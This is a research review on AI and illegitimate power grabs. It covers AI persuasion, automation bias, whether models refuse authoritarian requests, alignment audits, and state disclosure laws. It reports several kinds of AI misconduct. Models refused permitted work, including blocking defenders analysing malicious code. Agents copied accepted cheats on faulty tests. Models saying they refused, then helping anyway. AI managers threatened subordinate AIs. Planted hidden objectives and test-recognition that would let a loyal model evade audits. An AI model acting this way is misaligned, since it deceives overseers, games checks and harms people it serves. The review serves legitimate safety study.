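In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that conspiracy believers who argued with GPT-4 became about 20% less confident in their beliefs on average, and the change lasted at least two months. This surprised many psychologists, who had thought evidence could do little to change such beliefs.

The same researchers have since looked for the reason in two experiments with 2,193 Americans, reported in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). In the second experiment, one group discussed their theory with an AI that argued against it, while a control group discussed something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 14.6 points in the first group and 1.4 in the control group. Among those who had leaned towards believing their theory, 23% of the first group now leaned against it,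 compared with 1.5% of the control group.

In the other experiment, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Neither warning people that the AI would try to change their minds nor halving the length of its replies made a detectable difference, though the experiment could have missed moderate differences. But when the AI had to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, belief fell by 3.8 points instead of 10.9. This is encouraging for AI reasoning tools because people responded to evidence, which a journalist or a rival AI system could also supply.

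Simple AI verdicts on news stories have a weaker record. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), Matthew DeVerna and colleagues showed about 2,000 Americans political headlines, with or without ChatGPT's verdicts. ChatGPT recognised 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not improve people's overall ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas human fact-checks did. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false. The model tested is now several generations old, and newer ones make fewer such mistakes, but readers may be no better at catching those that remain.

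A chatbot seems to be about as good as a search engine for people who want to look something up. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), British participants researched subjects such as immigration and climate change with one or the other, and both groups learned similar amounts.

All of this assumes that the AI system is meant to inform. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*). About nine in ten of the theories were rated false in fact-checking. The table shows the change in belief on the same 0-to-100 scale.

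| AI system | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o as sold | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

Truth had no consistent advantage over falsehood unless someone designed the AI to give it one. The researchers also tested GPT-5.2, which mostly did not follow the instruction to mislead. It argued against the conspiracy theory in 62.5% of those conversations, and belief fell by 14 points. In the first experiment, people's trust in AI rose more after a conversation that promoted a conspiracy theory than after one that debunked it.

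The instruction to be truthful cut the harmful effect by about two-thirds. Much of the remaining effect came from true but selective facts, which would be harder for an auditor to object to than a lie. The instruction is also only a line of text that the head of an AI company could delete, so its value as a safeguard against a power grab depends on who controls the model.

After the conversations in which the AI promoted a theory, participants learned in another session that it had misled them and saw its false claims rebutted. Their belief in the theory then fell below its starting level. Someone plotting a power grab would not arrange that second session, so the public would need an adviser that the plotter did not control. This is a reason to want several independent developers.

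It was also harder to get people to support a theory in public than to get them to believe it. In a mock social media task, AI that argued against a theory cut the share of people who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. AI that promoted a theory raised that share by less than nine points, whichever model was used. If the same holds for real posts, people may spread false beliefs more slowly than they form them.

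### Persuasion and its reach

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of what makes AI persuasive, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which 19 language models talked to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The most effective approach was to supply a lot of facts. Models told to do this shifted opinions by 10.6 percentage points relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. About two-fifths of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

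The models' claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. When a version of GPT-4o had to argue with information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers found little sign that false claims persuaded better than true ones. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims.

In this study, a small open model that can run on a laptop also matched or beat a much larger commercial one at persuasion. It used a tool the researchers built, which scored at least 12 possible replies at each turn and chose the most persuasive. Persuasive AI will therefore be hard for one group to monopolise, which removes one route to a power grab but also puts the technique within reach of small conspiracies.

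Resisting a power grab requires action as well as opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British participants in total, in which AI models asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Compared with a conversation on a neutral subject, the persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the approaches that changed the most opinions were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Supplying facts, which was among the best ways to change opinions, was the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign, though it still helped.

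The AI mainly got signatures from people who already agreed with the petition. A tool that explains a threat may therefore inform people without getting them to act, which is a gap in the argument that an informed public would organise in time. Opponents of a power grab would also need tools that help them act together. Signing a petition is easy, so the experiments do not show whether AI could get people to strike or to stand in front of soldiers.

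Participants in most of these studies were paid to have a political conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built the chatbot, recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states, and gave them a month to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

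Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), barely distinguishable from zero. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would shift the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation would shift it by 21.

One obstacle was that the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw the topic mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation prompts. The brief mentions also had little effect on the users who saw them. Users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it.

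A slant has more effect when the user has come to discuss the subject. In an earlier part of the same study, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. A version secretly favourable to social media moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had found a similar effect in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. A writing assistant with a hidden slant influenced both what participants wrote and what they later said they believed.

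These results make it less likely that an AI company could covertly persuade a whole country to accept a power grab. They are less reassuring about ministers, legislators and their staff, who matter most to a plotter. These people may discuss policy with AI all day, so a slanted model would have far more chances to influence them than it would have with the average voter. A company could also train a slant into its model instead of adding it to the instructions, and spread it over many subjects.

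Eight weeks is a very short time for studying gradual disempowerment. The effect did not clearly grow over that period, but the experiment could not show what a decade of relying on the same adviser would do. Users also rarely bring up politics, which limits honest tools too. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in which elections and voting accounted for about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026. A truthful system cannot warn people about a subject they never raise unless it brings up politics uninvited, which annoyed users in the experiment.

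### Forecasting with an AI adviser

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people an AI assistant to help them predict events such as market prices. The researchers instructed one group's assistant to reason like a top human forecaster and deliberately made another group's assistant overconfident. A control group used a weaker model that offered no forecasts of its own. Both stronger assistants improved accuracy, by between 24% and 28%.

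Bad advice helped surprisingly much, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that the experiment did not isolate the cause. People may have taken useful background from the overconfident assistant and ignored its tone, or the conversation may have made them think harder. A careless assistant is an easier problem than one designed to mislead people about a particular event. If a secretly loyal system forecast accurately for years and then lied once, about a coup, its record would make the lie more convincing.

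AI has since improved so much that people may have little to add. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that AI systems in Metaculus forecasting tournaments still trailed the platform's best human forecasters in 2024 and 2025. By the summer of 2026, a team of the ten best bots had reached a statistical tie with a team of ten professionals, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites work in which AI forecast geopolitical events better than people did. A legislature could use such forecasts to spot trouble sooner, which would help with both risks, but a ministry could also use them to justify doing without its analysts.

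A crowd's average forecast is accurate partly because its members make different mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* warns that they may start to make the same ones if they all privately consult the same AI system. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for a loss of diversity and did not consistently find it, but their participants made only a few forecasts. The problem resembles the earlier arithmetic, in which 20 officials who share an adviser effectively become one.

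### People who check a machine's recommendations

Experiments on automation bias began long before modern AI. In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students flew a simulated aircraft with or without a computer that alerted them to problems. Students without the computer caught 97% of the problems, while students with it caught only 59% of the problems it did not flag, even though their other instruments displayed those problems correctly.

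Expertise makes people less likely to be misled by wrong AI advice, but it doesn't fully protect them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced readers were right 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced. Training in AI may not solve the problem either. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Doctors who saw only sound AI advice scored 85% on diagnosis, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73%.

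The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested the kind of reviewer that European law relies on to prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant for a job or loan from each of 12 pairs of real applicants, and earned more if the chosen applicant had done well at a related task. About a third worked without AI, another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those with an AI which kind they had and that the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

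Despite the warning, the professionals were just as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. Those working without either system somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The fair system did not remove discrimination by nationality.

Yet the professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as distrust of the algorithm more than automation bias. But the AI's prejudice still influenced the reviewers' choices, so the check failed even though they deferred far less often than the nine times in ten assumed in the earlier arithmetic. The Commission's notice of the study, EU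 Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), calls for going beyond purely human checks.

Interviews with 13 of the participants gave more reason to worry about power grabs. They saw themselves as representing their employer and said they would put the company's interests above their own view of what was fair. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. An official who waits for the employer's permission to object would be a poor safeguard if the employer were the one seizing power.

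*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, reviews 106 experiments and is the broadest evidence here. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone where people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people. This supports the earlier prediction that oversight requirements will weaken as AI improves, and is probably the most important result here for gradual disempowerment.

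### Designs that make review more independent

One possible improvement is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two related designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which 199 people looked for ways to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to choose first, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. People accepted wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they were shown the suggestion with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so employers might well drop them in response to staff feedback.

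Deciding before seeing the AI's advice also has a drawback. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays with AI assistance. Those who recorded a provisional opinion first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The design seems to protect independence more than accuracy. That makes it a poor choice for a hospital with a very good AI system, but the right one for an officer who must approve the use of force as a constitutional check.

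In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions and required some of them to correct any error they reported. The extra work made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions. An institution that wants real review should therefore make rejection as easy as approval. A leader who wants compliance could, without removing any reviewers, require a written justification for every refusal.

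None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether reviewers lose their skill after years of agreeing with a machine. The experiments also gave reviewers a fixed role in the procedure, but the larger danger in gradual disempowerment may be that a manager looks at the reviewers' results and eliminates their job.

### Asking people to do wrong

Most review experiments test whether people notice a mistake. Stopping a power grab depends on whether they refuse an order they know is wrong, which is harder to study ethically. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), by Nils Köbis and colleagues, comes fairly close to testing this. Participants reported the results of dice rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the results themselves. When they could delegate the reporting to a machine and set its goal somewhere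 between accuracy and profit, only around one in seven were honest.

In further experiments, participants wrote instructions for either another person or an AI model. The human agents usually refused to cheat outright, although cheating would have paid them more, while the AI models usually complied. If this pattern holds in government, replacing officials with AI would make it easier for leaders to ask for something wrong and more likely that they would get it. But the agents gave up only a little money by refusing, whereas a soldier or civil servant can lose a career, and in some countries much more.

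Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s put people under greater pressure. A researcher in a laboratory coat ordered participants to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks. The shocks were fake, and the other person was an actor. In one version, 26 of 40 participants continued to the highest level. In another, two more actors posed as fellow participants and refused to continue, and only 4 of 40 participants reached the highest level. Historians have since questioned how many participants believed the shocks were real, but the difference between the two versions is large.

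It suggests that the earlier arithmetic, which assumes that officials decide independently, understates what is lost when AI takes over most of the posts. The remaining officials would have fewer colleagues whose refusal could encourage their own. They would also be a less random group than Milgram's participants, because a leader who needs only five human officials can choose them much more carefully than one who needs 20.

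## Tests of whether AI models can act as a check

If AI takes over most of the posts in an army or a ministry, the best chance of a refusal to take part in a power grab may lie with the AI. Leading developers say their models should refuse to help anyone seize power. Researchers have begun to test whether the models do refuse, and whether auditors could detect tampering with them.

### What developers promise

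The January 2026 version of Anthropic's model spec, which the company calls a constitution, tells its model, Claude, to refuse "actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if the request comes from Anthropic. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, points out that the document encourages such refusals rather than merely permitting them. The constitution's reasoning is close to Forethought's. Claude should judge whether power is legitimate by whether someone is gaining it through a fair process, remains accountable and is acting openly. Helping a group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is on a short list of things Claude must never do.

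OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is less direct about seizures of power. Its red lines rule out using the company's models for persecution, mass surveillance or "eroding participation in civic processes", which would cover much of what a plotter needs. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company doesn't go further because, if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on morality very broadly.

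Anthropic's approach should catch more, including orders that are legal but illegitimate. It also relies more on the judgement of the model and the company that trained it. A government might reasonably object to a supplier whose product decides which government orders are legitimate.

Neither document contains an explicit military exemption, but the two differ in scope. OpenAI says its red lines apply "across all deployments", which on its face includes armies and intelligence agencies. Its promise not to use hidden instructions to compromise a model's objectivity covers only the company's own products, such as ChatGPT. Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it, which leaves room for an exception where a refusal would matter most.

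### Whether models refuse

In *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Andrew Hall wrote 138 scenarios based on what authoritarians have done, such as spying on dissidents and spreading disinformation. In March 2026 he tested five models on them. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

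Hall then disguised the requests as routine programming jobs. The authoritarian purpose was still obvious from the code, but all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database. Claude Opus 4.6 added logging to a system that gave worse answers to a company's critics. AI judges scored the responses, and Hall had not yet checked their scores against human ratings. However, results this lopsided are unlikely to depend on the judges.

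The programming tests are the most similar to Colonel Kim's situation in Seoul, where he was asked only to approve some helicopter flights. The models had more information than he did, because the purpose of the request was in the code.

Newer models seem to do better. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* copied scores for 20 models from the test's public leaderboard in July 2026, when the test used 103 scenarios that developers had not seen. Claude Fable 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 resisted 91% of them, while DeepSeek V4 Pro resisted 12% and Llama 4 Maverick resisted none. Some of the article's more detailed figures contradict one another, so it is safest to rely only on the wide spread between models. That spread is bad news because a plotter who can choose the supplier needs only one capable model that obeys.

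Most requests for help with gaining power are much less sinister than Hall's. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models on 576 requests set in workplaces, markets, governments and elsewhere. None specified illegal or harmful means. The models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of requests to reduce someone else's power without gaining any, and 23.6% of requests to take power from someone else. In this last group, they refused 13.8% of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3% of requests to take it from a whole society.

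All 24 models ranked the same way in how often they refused each of the three kinds of request, so they seem to respond to what makes a power grab objectionable. But the right refusal rate is hard to determine, because seeking power can mean wanting the boss's job rather than planning a coup. Martorell and colleagues tested the models with reasoning switched off, and their preliminary analysis of eight models suggests that reasoning makes refusals less common.

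Models are good at spotting flagrant violations of the law of war. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment in which eight models received 322 requests for help with such violations, for example advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of the requests, and the best refused more than 98%. Applying military law in detail is harder for them. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 models against American military doctrine and found systematic failures.

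A model can also say it refuses a request and then help with it. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), ChatGPT complied with 8 of 18 requests for help with disinformation and censorship. In one case it said it could not help suppress dissidents, then described how a government could combine camera footage, phone records and social media to identify protest organisers.

### Pressure from the person in charge

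Someone seizing power from inside an institution would probably control the AI's instructions and could claim official authority. Several tests suggest that this makes a large difference to how models behave. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) measured how often 17 models expressed authoritarian attitudes. The models expressed these attitudes much less often in realistic writing tasks than in questionnaires, but a simple authoritarian instruction from the operator pushed 15 of them towards more authoritarian answers.

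Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 models act as purchasing assistants for a company. Demands from managers, financial incentives and news of what happened to others who broke the rules each led to large failures to comply with regulations. Stating the rule in the model's instructions was not enough to ensure compliance. Stating the penalty could backfire, because the model might then weigh it against the benefits of breaking the law. Developers of law-following AI should therefore test how it acts under pressure from a manager, rather than rely on neutral questions about what the law requires.

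Claims of authority may be the hardest case, since a president attempting a self-coup really is the president. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which covers the company's pre-release tests, reports that the model accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than the earlier Claude Opus 5, so newer models will not necessarily do better.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes a measure called "Undermining liberal democracy", which covers help with planning coups and self-coups, as well as election tampering. Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, announced that Anthropic was using his test both to train and to evaluate its models, but the system card says only that the test inspired the measure. If Anthropic does train on the test, its models might do well on the test's scenarios and still fail on others. Hall wants new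 scenarios that developers cannot see in advance.

He also concedes that the head of an AI company or a powerful official could always get around a model's guardrails. This is certainly true of a chief executive who can retrain the model. Refusals are a better defence against customers who cannot retrain it and opportunists who would give up after a few failed attempts. If most potential plotters are opportunists, as Forethought suspects, refusals would still provide considerable protection.

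### When refusing is a cost

Models can also refuse people they should help. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked models for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by someone with no right to impose them. The models refused 75.4% of the time. In most cases they engaged with the reasons why the rule didn't deserve obedience, but declined anyway. This is a serious problem for using AI as a constitutional check, because a model that behaves this way might refuse to help with a coup and then, once the plotters had issued decrees, refuse to help people defy those decrees.

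Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Live in the Future describes a July 2026 attack by autonomous AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked them because the evidence contained real malicious code. They instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, on their own machines. Investigators of a secretly loyal AI system could face the same obstacle. In earlier tests by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, models often refused to assist with safety research, but such refusals had almost disappeared in Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7.

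In ordinary government work, Hall points out, a request to streamline content moderation could come from a legitimate regulator or a censor, and the model may be unable to tell which. A ministry that keeps running into unjustified refusals will probably change suppliers or insist on a version without them, and the next minister could use that version too.

Claude Fable 5's 91% score on Hall's test covers only authoritarian scenarios, so *The Alignment Tax* goes too far when it treats the score as a sign that the model refuses 91% of what people ask. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 was less susceptible to misuse than its predecessor and refused fewer harmless requests, so developers can improve on both at once, at least for now.

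### Finding a hidden objective

All of these tests measure how a model responds to requests. A secretly loyal model would pass them until its owner needed its help, which is why Forethought and others want alignment audits.

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known trial of an alignment audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model whose hidden objective was to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the automated graders developers use in training. It did this even when users would not want it to, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams who did not know the objective had three days to find it.

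| Teams | Access | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Three teams | The model's internal workings and its training data | Yes, all three |
| One team | Conversations with the model only | No |

The successful teams searched the training data, probed the model with unusual prompts and used tools that pick out concepts in its internal activity. The result supports audits only when auditors have deep access to the model and its training data. An outside evaluator who can only talk to a company's model has the same limited access as the team that failed. The auditors also knew there was something to find, and nobody was trying to obstruct them. A chief executive who had planted a loyalty in a model would presumably edit the training data before handing it over.

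Automation could make audits cheaper and more frequent. Later in 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic built an AI agent to investigate the same model. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of single attempts, and pooling the findings of many attempts raised this to 42%. *AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, extended the work to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalty to a country. Its AI investigator did much better on some models than on others, and tools that worked well on their own often did not help the investigator. An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour.

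Anthropic now runs large automated audits before it releases a model. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic had other Claude models conduct about 2,600 investigations, each containing up to dozens of conversations. Opus 4.8 occasionally cooperated with extreme misuse, including attempts to build biological weapons. The company then gave Claude Mythos Preview access to many internal staff discussions and asked it whether the published assessment was fair. It answered that the assessment was broadly accurate, but that no test was designed specifically to detect a model that behaves well just to get through training. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of this.

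That criticism is useful, and it came from a model built by the same company. If someone had planted a loyalty in the whole family of models, the investigators and the reviewer might share it. Opus 4.8 could also very consistently distinguish records of real use inside Anthropic from most test conversations. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, its behaviour changed only moderately. But a model hiding a loyalty would need to recognise tests so that it could behave well in the audit and wait to act on that loyalty.

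### Whether AI systems can watch one another

Several models together might be reliable even if no single one is, as long as they do not all fail at once. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested something close to this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent received a programming task with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The agents were told not to cheat and to report the problem if they could not finish. Some also saw a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected.

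Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. When they saw a teammate's cheat that the check had accepted, 94% cheated. Part of the increase came from the agents simply learning how acceptance worked. In an experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, Luna agents cheated fairly often even with none, but a single example had a large effect on all three models.

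| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Detecting a cheat did not always stop agents from using it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat still used it. Warnings from an honest agent worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record left the cheat unlabelled, compared with 82% if the check had already accepted it. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 30% were cheating after three rounds if the honest agents stayed silent, and 12% if they posted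 warnings.

Suppose, as in the earlier arithmetic, that an order has to pass through 15 AI systems in turn, and each complies 7% of the time. If they decide independently, the chance that all 15 comply is practically zero. Now suppose each can see what the others did, a plotter has arranged for the first to comply, and the rest each comply 94% of the time, like Vaid's agents. The chance that the other 14 all comply is about 42% (0.94¹⁴). If it takes two refusals to stop the order, the plotter succeeds about 80% of the time.

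Cheating on a faulty test is much less serious than obeying an unlawful order, and models may resist unlawful orders more firmly. Still, the pattern resembles Singh's account of coups, in which officers join the side they expect others to join. It is also the reverse of Milgram's experiment with the two actors who refused.

The results suggest that AI monitors should come from different developers, since models differed so much, and should reach their verdicts before seeing anyone else's. People also review more independently when they decide before seeing the AI's answer. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, most of the tendency to cheat on the next problem disappeared. Keeping rejected work out of the shared record might also help, though Vaid has not tested that.

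Putting one AI system in charge of others could also weaken their ability to act as a check. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management* put AI models in charge of a subordinate AI that refused a task. Models from companies other than Anthropic threatened the subordinate's existence in 89 of 120 conversations, while Anthropic's models did so in 1 of 60. An institution that wants its AI systems to be able to refuse should not let one of them manage the others without supervision.

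Tests also need to cover what the monitors depend on, not just how many there are. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how civilians could lose control of military AI, argues that dividing power among AI systems helps only if no single coalition can disable every way of recovering control. Finding the smallest coalition that could do so is a hitting-set problem, which here means finding the smallest group that includes, for each recovery route, at least one party that the route depends on. An army might have five ways to shut down its robots, but if all five run through the same cloud provider, that company alone could disable them.

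### What a refusal does for gradual disempowerment

A model that reliably refused to help with a coup would do very little against gradual disempowerment, because there would usually be nothing for it to refuse. If one model declined to do a firm's accounts because accountants would lose influence, the firm would use another. In *PowerBench*, the refusal rate for requests to gain power at nobody's expense was 3.1%. That is probably about right for each request on its own, but gradual disempowerment is the combined effect of millions of such requests.

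Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to avoid undermining people's ability to think for themselves and govern themselves. A test by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, suggests that this kind of restraint is much weaker than restraint about obvious harm. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people of plainly harmful things, but they refused only 15–20% of requests to argue for undermining human control. It is not clear that they should refuse more often, since people need to be able to hear arguments for handing decisions to AI, if only to answer them.

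Models are also more likely to refuse to give power to other AI systems. When Martorell and colleagues rewrote their requests so that the user was an AI agent, the odds of a refusal roughly doubled for requests that would shift power. Such refusals might slow down an AI system that tried to gain influence, unless it pretended to be human. They would not affect a minister who hands over a department's decisions to an AI because it makes them faster.

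Reliable refusals could even speed up the loss of influence, as law-following AI could, by making governments readier to replace their officials.

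## Disclosure laws and government AI contracts in practice

Outsiders can test a model for obedience or hidden loyalties only if they know it exists. Until recently, developers decided how much to reveal. The European Union and three American states have now passed laws that require some disclosure, and several governments publish registers of the AI they use.

### What developers have to reveal

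The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026, and most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new model. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the report covers the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on them, the results of the developer's risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that developers whose system cards already contain this information have little more to do.

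A company doesn't have to publish a report on a model it keeps for its own use. But its framework has to cover the risks of using models internally, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks. The bill makes these summaries confidential and exempts them from the state's public records law, according to its official digest, reproduced by the legislation tracker Plural Policy.

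New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies much of this. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write rules for developers, who must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The insurance publisher IRMI notes that each report must state whether the incident involved a model used internally.

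Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. It mainly adds an annual independent audit of large developers from 2028, which no other state had required, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Until then, a state office that receives a developer's summary will mostly have to trust that it is accurate.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with binding rules in the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models send the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and, before releasing each model in Europe, a detailed report on it. The public may see only a summary. Most leading Western developers signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The Act applies mainly to models that a company puts on the market. Developers who plan a release must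 start assessing the model while they are still building it, but the rules may not cover a model that never leaves the company.

| Law | Who learns about unreleased models | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The emergency services office, through confidential summaries | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The new state office, through summaries every three months | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
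| EU AI Act | The AI Office, mainly when the developer plans a release | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's original bill would have allowed fines ten times as high, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, while California's fine for one violation would equal about ten minutes of revenue. The American laws therefore rely mostly on the threat of embarrassment, which is weak when the summaries are secret.

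### What a plotter could leave out

The state laws cover the unreleased models that worry Forethought most. But Forethought wanted sensitive information to go to several groups that could act on it, including legislators from every major party, while California sends it to one office that reports to the governor.

The larger problem is that the definition of catastrophic risk may not cover a coup. According to a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or a billion dollars of damage. The harm must also come from particular kinds of event, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that AI carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. A coup might not kill anyone, and the AI involved might be under very close human control.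 The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

The law covers secret loyalties just as poorly. Developers must report a model that deceives them to evade their controls if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely, but a chief executive who had planted the loyalty would not be deceived. SB 53's main whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents, but an engineer on another team might be the one who notices the loyalty. These laws would therefore expose a power grab only if it also looked like an ordinary safety problem.

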